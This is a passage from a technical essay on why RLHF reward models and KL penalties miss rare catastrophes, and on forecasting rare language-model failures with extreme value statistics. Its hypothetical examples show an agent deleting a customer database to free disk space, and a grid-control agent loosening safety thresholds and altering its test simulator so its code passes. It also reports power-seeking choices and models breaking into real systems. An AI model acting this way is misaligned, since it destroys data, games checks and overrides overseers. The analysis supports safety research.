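### How much more likely a KL limit lets a rare event become

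To see how well the KL penalty protects against a rare event, let q be the event's probability under the starting policy and p its probability after training. Dividing all trajectories into those with the event and those without it cannot increase the divergence, so

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL

The unit of divergence with natural logarithms is the nat. For an event that starts at one in a million, the inequality gives these limits:

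| KL divergence, in nats | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

Ten nats over a response of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) averages only 0.02 nats per token.

These figures are worst cases, reached only if all of the divergence goes into making this one event more likely and the policy controls whether it happens. The maintenance agent also starts with a one-in-a-million risk of losing data, and training moves its policy by about 4.6 nats. The inequality would allow a 38% chance of data loss, but the actual chance is 0.01%, because the policy controls only whether to take the shortcut, not whether the backup has failed.

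A catastrophe becomes much more likely if the policy can cause it directly and doing so raises the policy's score. Suppose a reward model gives points for freeing disk space, and its training data contain no run that deleted a customer database. Deleting the database would free more space than any ordinary clean-up. If deletion scored 1.5 points more than the alternatives and the KL penalty coefficient β was 0.1, the optimal policy would delete the database in 77% of runs, even if the starting policy did so only once in a million.

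Developers could make the penalty heavier. With β at 1 instead of 0.1, the maintenance agent's use of the shortcut would rise only from 1% to 2.7%. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so a safe improvement with the same starting probability and score would spread just as slowly.

### Low average error, high regret

A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over the training data, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure a policy's regret from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution "safe" for a given error ε and regret L if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

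They show that if the data give some probability to every action in every state, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the allowed error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest combination of state and action. If that probability is one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 7 parts in 100 million, even under the most favourable conditions.

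For a fixed error ε, they prove that the data are unsafe if a policy exists that

- has regret of at least L, and
- produces only states and actions that together make up less than ε of the data.

Suppose a reward model matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's behaviour, which it scores very highly. That behaviour is so rare in the data that the model's average error stays below ε, yet the bad policy maximises the model's score. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two share any behaviour, no data distribution is safe, because the behaviour of at least one of them must have probability ε or less. When ε is 1%, a hundred such policies are enough.

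Fluri and colleagues extend this to RLHF with a KL penalty. Their theorem assumes that the compared responses come from the starting policy, and that this policy gives every response a nonzero probability but gives at least one bad response to every prompt a sufficiently low one. They think language models probably meet these conditions, since each prompt has a vast number of possible responses. Their example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could score it highly with hardly any increase in training error, because almost no such answers appear in the data.

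The maintenance agent shows how small the error can be. Suppose half of all runs use the shortcut, and a reward model scores every outcome correctly except destroyed data, which it scores at 1, the same as a lucky run. One run in 20,000 destroys data, so the average error is only 0.005% of the reward's range. Yet the policy that maximises this score always takes the shortcut, which gives it a regret of 1.

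These worst-case results establish that a reward model can be harmful despite having a low error, but not that training would produce such a model. Fluri and colleagues regard them as only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use, and note that deep learning usually does better than its worst case. When a catastrophe is missing from the training data, though, a harmful reward model is plausible, because labellers who judge by results would teach it to favour the shortcut unless knowledge from pretraining counteracted their labels.

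### When some scores are far too high

The KL penalty can also fail if the reward model occasionally overestimates a response's reward by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error.

Their main theorem concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average score above M.

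The proof raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for a constant c. Because each of those scores is at least t, this adds roughly c or more to the average. The KL cost is about

(c/t) ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

which approaches zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. The table gives the cost when c is 10, for a heavy tail with P(U > t) = 1/t³ and a light tail with P(U > t) = e^(−t).

| Score t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
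|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting policy 99,999 times in 100,000 and otherwise gives a response that the reward model wildly overrates. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one can't have a much higher true reward. The average score can therefore grow without limit while the true reward barely changes. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

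The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They also prove that if the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

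To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Scores for random strings of tokens were less clear for the larger model. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string they found in 1% of its responses would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats but raise its average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and larger or newer reward models could behave differently.

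### Why a missing catastrophe is a different problem

Kwa and colleagues' main theorem concerns scores that are occasionally far too high, whereas a missing catastrophe involves true rewards that are occasionally terrible, and the scores need not look unusual. When the maintenance agent destroys the database, its true reward is −50,000, but a reward model trained without examples of such losses may score the run at 1. The error is then +50,001, which cancels out the extreme true reward and leaves an ordinary score.

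Kwa and colleagues note in a footnote that scores can be light-tailed even when the true reward and the error are both heavy-tailed. They call this unusual and do not expect it in practice, but it can happen whenever a reward model overlooks a rare and severe loss. They could not detect this by measuring scores. Their reassuring theorem would not apply either, because the true reward and the error would be closely linked.

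Their main theorem is relevant here when applied to losses instead of scores. If the starting policy's true losses are heavy-tailed, even a very strict KL limit permits policies with arbitrarily large average losses. For example, a limit of 0.1 nats would let a one-in-a-million loss of 50,000 become likely enough to bring the average loss to about 600 per run. Training will move towards such a policy if causing the loss raises the score, as when deleting a database frees disk space.

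The two problems can also call for opposite remedies. Limiting scores to a fixed range prevents the runaway averages in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, but they warn that a stock-trading agent with limited rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. If developers clipped the maintenance agent's rewards to between −1 and 1, a shortcut that destroyed data once in 10,000 attempts and scored 1 on the rest would average 0.9998, even if the training data included many such disasters.

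### A stricter limit on rare responses

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α = [1/(α − 1)] ln E₀[(π/π₀)^α]

where E₀ is an average over the starting policy's responses and π/π₀ is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. A higher order makes a large increase in a response's probability more expensive, even if the response remains rare.

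With α at 2, the divergence for the policy in the last row of the heavy-tail table would be 18.4 nats instead of 0.0003. A limit of ten nats would let a one-in-a-million event reach a probability of 15%, compared with 76% under the same limit on the KL divergence.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise above the starting policy's. The result covers scores whose probability of lying more than t from their average is at most 2 exp[−(t/K)^θ], for some positive K and θ. When θ is below 1, this allows many heavy tails, though not the power law in the example above. The ceiling on the average score is proportional to

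2^(1/θ) [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2

where c depends only on α and θ. A smaller θ means a heavier tail and a higher ceiling, but the ceiling remains finite.

To test the penalty, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger reward model. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs, which left the ranking of responses unchanged. With a KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose at first, then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and then levelled off.

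In another experiment, the policy could search for meaningless strings of tokens that earned high scores. The results were similar, with a decline under the KL penalty and a plateau under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

These experiments don't separate the effect of the divergence's form from the effect of a stricter penalty. Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight, but a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence for the same change in policy. The judge was another reward model. If its training data lacked a catastrophe, it could rate a dangerous policy as highly as the reward model used to train the policy did.

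When a catastrophe is missing from the training data, the Rényi penalty helps most if the dangerous behaviour itself is rare at the start. It heavily penalises turning a one-in-a-million deletion into a habit, even if no designer has thought of that danger. It does little about the maintenance agent's shortcut, because only the shortcut's consequence is rare. The starting policy already uses the shortcut in 1% of runs, and raising that to 99.6% gives a divergence of only about 4.6 nats under either measure, so the penalty is small.

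### Agents that can reach more outcomes

A more capable agent has more ways to raise its score, including ways that no labeller has considered. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs software for a power grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Small outages become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A fund that sells crash insurance can similarly report steady gains while exposed to a rare, large loss.

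They then ask how much information a reward function must contain about the designer's wishes to keep a very capable agent safe. Let V† be the lowest acceptable value, and let V₀ be a level slightly above the value of optimising an objective unrelated to those wishes. If a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, then the information required is at least

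(1/a) × KL(V† ‖ V₀)

where the second factor is the KL divergence between two coin flips, with V† and V₀ as their chances of heads. If V† is 0.5, V₀ is 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so even the 26 million pairs behind the reward model that Puri and Prakash tested would fall far short.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises its score exactly, and that the score depends only on outcomes. It also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, or about which outcomes the agent can reach. This last assumption is the weakest, because real reward models generalise, and a model that learns to penalise the loss of one database will probably penalise the loss of others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes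 with identical values and argue that the requirement could still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

The theorem does not explain the maintenance agent's failure either. Under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and danger comes from extraordinary competence, but even a very simple agent can skip a backup check. The theorem does give reason to doubt that designers can fix a reward model one catastrophe at a time. They can usually correct a failure once they know about it, but a very capable agent may have far more ways to fail than they could ever list.

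Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be worthwhile. For any amount of information, however small, there is a reward function containing only that much which, when optimised with a suitable KL penalty, produces a better policy than one chosen without any information. The proof assumes that some policies that look equally good beforehand turn out better than others. But it does not establish how much optimisation is safe, or that a developer's existing reward model is one that works.

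## Can unseen catastrophes be forecast from milder failures?

If a catastrophe is a larger version of failures already on record, developers can estimate how often it will happen from how quickly failures become rarer as they get worse. Engineers estimate the risk of great floods this way, and insurers use it to estimate the risk of very large claims. The method does not work when the catastrophe has a separate cause that has left no trace in the record.

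### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the largest values in a sample. A common version sets a high threshold u and ignores every loss below it. As Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) put the question, given that a loss exceeds the threshold, by how much does it do so? For most familiar distributions, if u is high enough, the answer is close to a generalised Pareto distribution:

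P(X − u > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the loss, σ sets the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), so each equal increase in the loss shrinks the probability by the same factor. Losses have an upper limit if ξ is negative and a heavy tail if it is positive. If ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, so no sample average can estimate it.

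*Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) fitted this distribution to large Danish fire insurance claims to price reinsurance that pays only above a high level. An insurer may have few past claims that large.

The shape parameter matters most where there are no data. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 runs of an agent, 100 of which caused losses above 1,000 dollars, and estimates σ at 1,000 dollars. The forecasts then depend on ξ as follows:

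| Shape parameter ξ | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 runs | Once in 10,000 runs | Once in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,300 | $5,600 | $10,200 |
| 0.2 | $3,900 | $8,600 | $27,500 |
| 0.4 | $4,800 | $14,300 | $98,000 |

With only 100 large losses, an estimate of 0.2 for ξ has a standard error of about 0.12, so 0 and 0.4 are both consistent with the data. This uncertainty hardly affects the estimated size of a one-in-a-thousand loss, but it changes the estimate for a one-in-a-million loss almost tenfold. The forecast probability of a million-dollar loss is about three in a billion runs if ξ is 0.4 and practically zero if ξ is 0.

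In December 1999, more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in one day on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous record, and an estimated 30,000 people died. Simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern. Coles and Pericchi (2003) reanalysed the earlier records in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* and found that such a storm had been much more plausible than those methods suggested. They used all the available data, allowed for conditions that change over time, and fully accounted for the uncertainty in their estimates. They warn that naive use of extreme value theory can create a false sense of security.

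In finance, Embrechts and colleagues use daily returns on the S&P 500 from 1960 to Friday, 16 October 1987 to estimate how bad a one-in-40-year daily loss would be. The following Monday, the index fell 20%, far more than on any day in those 27 years. In *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory*, Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair (1998) judged that enthusiasm for these methods in financial risk management was partly appropriate and partly exaggerated.

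### Scoring how close a language model comes to failure

Developers test a language model on perhaps thousands of inputs, and users then send it billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) points out that at that scale, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent. If a test records only whether each output was bad, and none was, the developer has nothing to extrapolate from.

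Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring how close each input comes to causing a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. Let p be the probability that an input produces the bad output. Its risk score is

ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. The score can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a higher p. They then assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of inputs scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

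log(fraction of inputs above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer inputs.

For example, suppose 1 test input in 100 has a score ψ above −2 and 1 in 10,000 has a score above −1. Raising the threshold by one point then makes inputs above it 100 times rarer.

| Risk score ψ | Probability of the bad output | Fraction of inputs above this score |
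|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06% | 1 in 100 (measured) |
| −1 | 6.6% | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 0 | 37% | 1 in a million (forecast) |
| +1 | 69% | 1 in 100 million (forecast) |

No tested input was likely to produce the bad output, but the line predicts that about one input in a deployment of 100 million will have at least a 69% chance of producing it.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The largest values of many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a shape parameter of 0 and implies a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training continues, and searching more inputs for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the line plausible, but the main evidence for it is how well it forecasts.

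### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these as a test and forecast the results for much larger sets. In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, on multiple-choice questions.

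The comparison method in the table fits a normal distribution to all the risk scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployed questions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of questions with p above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
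| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Fraction of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is large, but forecasts from bigger tests did better. When 900 questions were used to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The straight line also underestimated the highest p less often than the normal distribution did, in 34% of cases compared with 72%.

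A smaller experiment estimated p by sampling whole answers and checking them for a key piece of harmful information. The average error was only 0.17, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any question would reach a p of 50%.

The largest deployment in these experiments was at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of inputs, but checking this would be far too expensive. They also drew test and deployment questions from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

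Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address one weakness of this work, its reliance on a single harmful sentence, by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They use importance sampling to reduce the computation needed. They found that p can depend heavily on wording, so one version of a question is a poor guide to how a model will treat the topic. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. A rewording with the same meaning raised it to 19%.

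Estimates from many inputs were more useful. Angell and colleagues took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful questions, used 30% of them as a test set, and predicted the highest risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the fraction of test inputs with p no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new inputs has p above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions closely matched the results. But the new set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split would have put versions of the same questions in both. This made the task much easier than forecasting for a deployment with millions of inputs.

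### Where the line goes wrong

According to Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the method depends on two assumptions. The line must stay straight all the way to the rarest inputs in deployment, and the test must include the kinds of input that will score highest there. They show mathematically how each assumption contributes to the error:

forecast − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

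The remainder is small for some distributions but not for all.

| Part of the error | Cause | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rank term | Luck in which inputs the test happened to include | Usually too high |
| Curvature term | The true relationship bends away from a straight line | Too high or too low |
| Occupancy term | The test lacks a rare, risky kind of input that appears in deployment | Too low |

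The rank term exists even if the line is perfectly straight. The highest score in a test of 10,000 inputs is treated as a one-in-10,000 score, but by luck it is often rarer. The fitted line then makes high scores look more common than they are. In the worked example, a forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test would be about 0.33 too high on average, which turns a true 69% into about 77%. This error has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and in a safety test it at least tends to overstate the risk.

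The other two terms depend on the model, and they can outweigh the rank term. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They defined the bad output as a reply beginning with an offensive word. For every model, the method's forecasts from 44 test prompts underestimated the highest p at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

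Those figures come from very small tests, and the error can also go the other way. The average forecast from 5,000 prompts was too high for four measures from the same dataset, including a version of the offensive-word score. Three of the measures appeared to have an upper limit, but the forecast line continued past it. A developer who doesn't know the shape of the tail therefore can't correct the forecast just by adding a safety margin.

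### Training the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Extreme value methods in reinforcement learning are usually meant to lower a policy's risk, whereas this training is meant to make the risk predictable.

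A model could also become predictable by failing all the time. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore lets each score influence training only when doing so would lower that score.

They tested it in two settings. One was a password game in which a small language model had to keep a secret while users tried to extract it. Most attempts were moderately difficult to resist, but 0.32% used text that an algorithm had optimised to break the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than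 6. The highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

The second setting was a grid in which an agent had to reach a goal, with traps in about 0.15% of the layouts. The training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. The method did better only after a further correction to the forecasts, with a factor of 52 against 26 for ordinary training. Because these are squared errors, factors of 14 and 60 mean that typical errors shrank by factors of about 4 and 8.

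In the method's first trial on the toxic prompts, forecast errors fell at all four model sizes, but Schwarzer and Niekum checked some of the trained models and found that their replies were no longer usable and consisted mostly of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had measured it at the wrong point in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these results as evidence for the method. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept its replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

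They have tested the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and most of their risk scores measure only the first word, or part of a word, in a reply. Training a model to lower such a score could teach it to fail later in the reply rather than less often. They checked for this by sampling longer replies in the password game. The original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

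The more basic limit is that the training sets contained the rare kinds of input. The model was trained on optimised attacks on other passwords before it was tested on new ones, and the agent was trained on other layouts with traps. The training can therefore help when a small test happens to miss a danger that developers already have examples of, but not when nobody has an example.

### A kind of input that never came up

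Suppose one clean-up request in ten million comes from a server whose backup system reports success but saves nothing. The maintenance agent checks the report, sees no problem, and has a 95% chance of destroying the only copy of the data, which is a risk score of about +3. On all other servers, the scores follow the line in the worked example.

A test of 10,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of including no such server, but a deployment of 100 million would include about ten. The line forecasts scores above +3 in one request in a trillion, so they are 100,000 times more common than forecast. The test would almost certainly have produced the same ten highest scores, and therefore the same line, if every backup system worked.

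This is the peso problem again. The milder failures are real and the forecast may describe them perfectly, but they come from ordinary servers.

Even a test of a million requests would have a 90% chance of missing the faulty backups, and it would take about 30 million requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the test excludes the catastrophe by design, adding more requests won't reveal it.

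More flexible statistics do not solve the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a generalised Pareto distribution can follow a tail that bends, but provides no information about a rare kind of input missing from the test. They also prove that a test and a deployment can be almost identical by two standard measures of similarity, including KL divergence, yet differ by any chosen amount in their highest scores. A designer who knew that high scores were at most, say, ten times as common in deployment as in testing could allow for this by forecasting for a deployment ten times as large, but the test cannot provide that limit.

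The Venezuelan storm may have been partly a case of this kind. *A case study of a "Dragon-King"* attributes the failure of standard models to poor modelling of the tail and of how extreme rainfall clusters. It finds that a mixture of several types of extreme rainfall, which varies with the season, explains the data reasonably well. A single curve fitted to all the rain would blur these types together. However, Coles and Pericchi found the storm much more plausible after carefully analysing the earlier records, so those records did contain some warning, unlike the results of tests that never use a faulty backup system.

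### When near misses share a cause with catastrophes

Extrapolation makes sense when a larger value of the same quantity would turn a near miss into a catastrophe. Suppose the agent sometimes deletes files that have changed since the last backup. The company loses an hour's work if the backup is an hour old and a month's work if it is a month old. A record of small losses then shows how old backups tend to be, which helps estimate the chance of a large loss from the same cause, but it gives almost no information about backups that were never saved.

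Harmful answers from a chatbot could plausibly share a cause in this way. If a model's tendency to refuse varies gradually from one question to the next, an input with a 1% chance of a harmful answer differs only in degree from one with a 70% chance. Jones and colleagues' results are consistent with this. But for each substance, a single model wrote all the questions, mostly from one set of instructions, so their data probably contained fewer unusual kinds of input than real users would send.

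Developers can check the assumption on known dangers by leaving one kind of input out of the test, fitting the line to the rest, and seeing whether it predicts the scores of the kind they left out. Schwarzer and Niekum did something similar in the password game by using only the mildest kind of attack as the test, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. If the line can't predict a known danger from milder ones, developers have little reason to trust it with unknown ones. A correct prediction would be more encouraging, but it would not show that the next danger has the same cause.

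The score must also measure the harm itself. A developer could measure how likely the maintenance agent is to skip the backup check, but that probability does not measure how often backups fail. The forecasts work better for catastrophes that the policy causes directly, such as deleting a live database to free space, because the developer can look for the deletion in the agent's output. Even then, someone must have thought of the failure first, because p is the probability of a named outcome.

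### From a forecast to a better reward model

No published study appears to have used such a forecast to correct a reward model. The obvious method would be to multiply the forecast probability of a catastrophe by its severity and subtract the result from the score of every run that takes the risk.

Present forecasts may not be accurate enough for this. Suppose a developer forecasts that the maintenance agent's shortcut destroys data once in 50,000 runs, the rate at which the shortcut's expected loss equals its gain. Jones and colleagues' average error in forecasting frequencies was about a factor of six. With an error of that size in either direction, the expected loss could be anywhere between 0.16 and 6 per run, against a gain of 1, so the developer could not tell from the forecast whether the agent should take the shortcut. A forecast would be more useful when the decision is less close,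 such as for an action with little benefit and a clearly unacceptable risk. The severity of a failure has to be estimated separately, because a risk score measures only how likely the failure is.

Training also makes a forecast out of date. Jones and colleagues forecast the behaviour of a fixed model, but a policy trained on the corrected scores would behave differently and could fail on different inputs. Developers would need to test the policy and forecast again after each round. Schwarzer and Niekum avoid this step by training the policy directly and leaving any reward model unchanged. If developers later resumed training against a reward model that still favoured the dangerous behaviour, the policy could learn it again.

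A more modest use of these forecasts would be to choose which answers labellers compare. Developers could find the inputs with the highest risk scores, sample answers until some were harmful, and add those answers to the comparisons. The reward model would then learn from failures that are rare in ordinary data. It would still have no example from the server whose backups save nothing, because the test never included that server.

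## Can evidence from outside the data supply the missing catastrophes?

A company whose tests include no broken backup systems can still learn about the danger from another company that lost a database to one. Economists whose records lack disasters have likewise studied other countries' histories, the prices traders pay for protection against a crash, and the beliefs people hold before they see any data. Developers of reward models could do something similar in each case.

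### Borrowing other people's disasters

Barro counted disasters in the pooled records of 35 countries. *Disasters implied by equity index options* (Backus, Chernov and Martin, 2009) describes such panels as a source of alternative histories that the United States might have had. The other countries' records make a difference, because a study the paper cites that used only American experience could explain just half of the equity premium.

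For reward models, the equivalent is a shared record of incidents. Suppose the maintenance agent's shortcut destroys data once in 10,000 runs, and 100 companies have each recorded 2,000 runs with it. Any one company has probably seen no loss. Together they have 200,000 runs and should expect about 20 losses, so their joint estimate of the risk would typically be off by about a fifth.

But that estimate may be wrong for every company in the pool. Suppose 95 of the companies keep a second backup and never lose data, while the other five each lose data once in 5,000 runs. The pooled rate is then 1 in 100,000, which makes the shortcut look worth +0.5 per run, when it is worth +1 to each of the 95 companies and −9 to each of the other five.

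Statisticians pool cases they consider exchangeable. These companies would be exchangeable if someone who knew everything about them except their losses had no reason to expect more losses at one than at another. A second backup is such a reason, so the 95 and the five belong in separate pools. But the five companies have only 10,000 runs between them, and there is a 14% chance that none of those runs destroyed data. The cases in a narrower group are more alike, but they include fewer disasters. Economists make the same trade-off when they apply Barro's rate to the United States, since they assume the country could have suffered something like the wartime collapse of Germany or Greece.

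The similarities that matter depend on the danger. When the danger is a backup that saves nothing, two companies are alike if they use the same backup software, even if their agents come from different developers. When the danger is an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation, the model and its training matter more. A developer who reads Anthropic's account of its models breaking into real systems can learn that a supposedly sealed test environment may have an open connection. But the rate at which Anthropic's models misbehaved there is much weaker evidence of how often another developer's models would.

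Incident reports also tend to leave out the runs in which nothing happened. Barro could calculate a rate because statisticians record a country's output in good years as well as bad. Twenty reports of lost databases prove that the shortcut can destroy data, but we can't tell how often it does without knowing the total number of runs. Labellers who read the reports could still decide to mark down any run that skips the backup check, and they could use the companies' losses to judge how severe the penalty should be.

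### What option prices imply about a crash

Option prices can reflect a disaster that is missing from the record, but we can't read its probability directly from them. An extra dollar is worth more in bad times, so people pay more for insurance than the odds alone would justify. "Risk-neutral probabilities" are the odds that prices would imply if a dollar were worth the same in every situation.

One of Backus and colleagues' examples has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that leaves consumption about 26% lower than it would otherwise have been. With risk aversion γ at 6.59, a dollar is worth about 7.2 times as much after the disaster, so the risk-neutral probability is

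(0.01 × 7.2) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 7.2) = 6.8%

Someone who took the price at face value would overestimate the danger almost sevenfold.

To separate the odds from this extra weight, Backus and colleagues combine two kinds of evidence. Prices of options that pay out at different levels of the S&P 500 provide the risk-neutral probabilities, and a model of investors' preferences converts these into true ones. They then compare the consumption disasters that option prices imply with those in a model based on the historical record. The slides for a talk that Backus and colleagues gave in 2011 include these results:

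| Consumption growth in one year | Probability from historical disasters | Probability from option prices |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 standard deviations below average (a fall of about 8% or more) | 0.90% | 0.86% |
| At least 5 standard deviations below average (a fall of about 14% or more) | 0.79% | 0.02% |

The two sources give similar probabilities for a fall of 8% or more, but option prices imply a probability about 40 times lower for a fall of 14% or more. With disasters this mild, γ has to be about 10 to explain the equity premium, compared with 5.4 for the historical disasters.

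The lower risk implied by option prices is not necessarily more accurate than the historical record. The conversion assumes that stock returns closely track consumption, that each year is independent of the last, and that γ never changes. Backus and colleagues show that option prices conflict with the last assumption, since they imply a γ of 14 when stocks fall by 10% and 3.5 when stocks rise by 10%. Their option model also has only one kind of sudden jump, which is small and occurs about 1.4 times a year. They consider adding a rarer and more severe kind, but cite a study of American stocks since 1926 in which a second kind of jump did not help to explain events like the Depression.

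### The missing disaster in currency trading

The American who held Mexican bonds for the extra interest was making a simple version of the carry trade. In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates and lends in one with high rates. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2011), in *Do peso problems explain the returns to the carry trade?*, conclude that the trade's profits reflect a peso problem. The trade earned an average of 4.8% a year from 1976 to 2009 when spread over 20 currencies, and its Sharpe ratio was about two and a half times that of American stocks. None of the usual measures of risk explained the profit.

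Burnside and colleagues compared the trade with a hedged version, in which the investor also buys an option that limits losses from exchange-rate changes. For six currencies between 1987 and 2009, the ordinary trade earned 3.0% a year and the hedged one earned 1.6%. After adjustment for risk, the hedged profit was not statistically different from zero.

The two returns make it possible to estimate a disaster that never happened. Let z and k be the average monthly gains of the ordinary and hedged trades in normal times, and let z′ and h be their results in the disaster. Let p be the disaster's monthly probability, and M the number of dollars lost in normal times that would hurt as much as one dollar lost in the disaster. If both trades are fairly priced, their gains and weighted losses cancel:

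(1 − p)z + pMz′ = 0

(1 − p)k + pMh = 0

Combining these gives z′ = h × z/k. The probability and the weight both drop out, so neither has to be guessed. The options fix h at about −1.05%, and the average monthly gains z and k were 0.25% and 0.13%. The missing disaster is therefore a monthly loss of only about 2%. The data already include a worse month, March 1991, when the 20-currency version of the trade lost 8.9%.

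A small loss can justify such a large profit only if it comes when investors desperately need money. Burnside and colleagues took a yearly disaster probability of 1.4% from a study of historical crises and calculated that M was 106. This does not fit easily with the historical record either. With γ at 4, consumption would have to fall by 69%, more than it did in wartime Germany or Greece. With γ at 10, a fall of 37% is enough.

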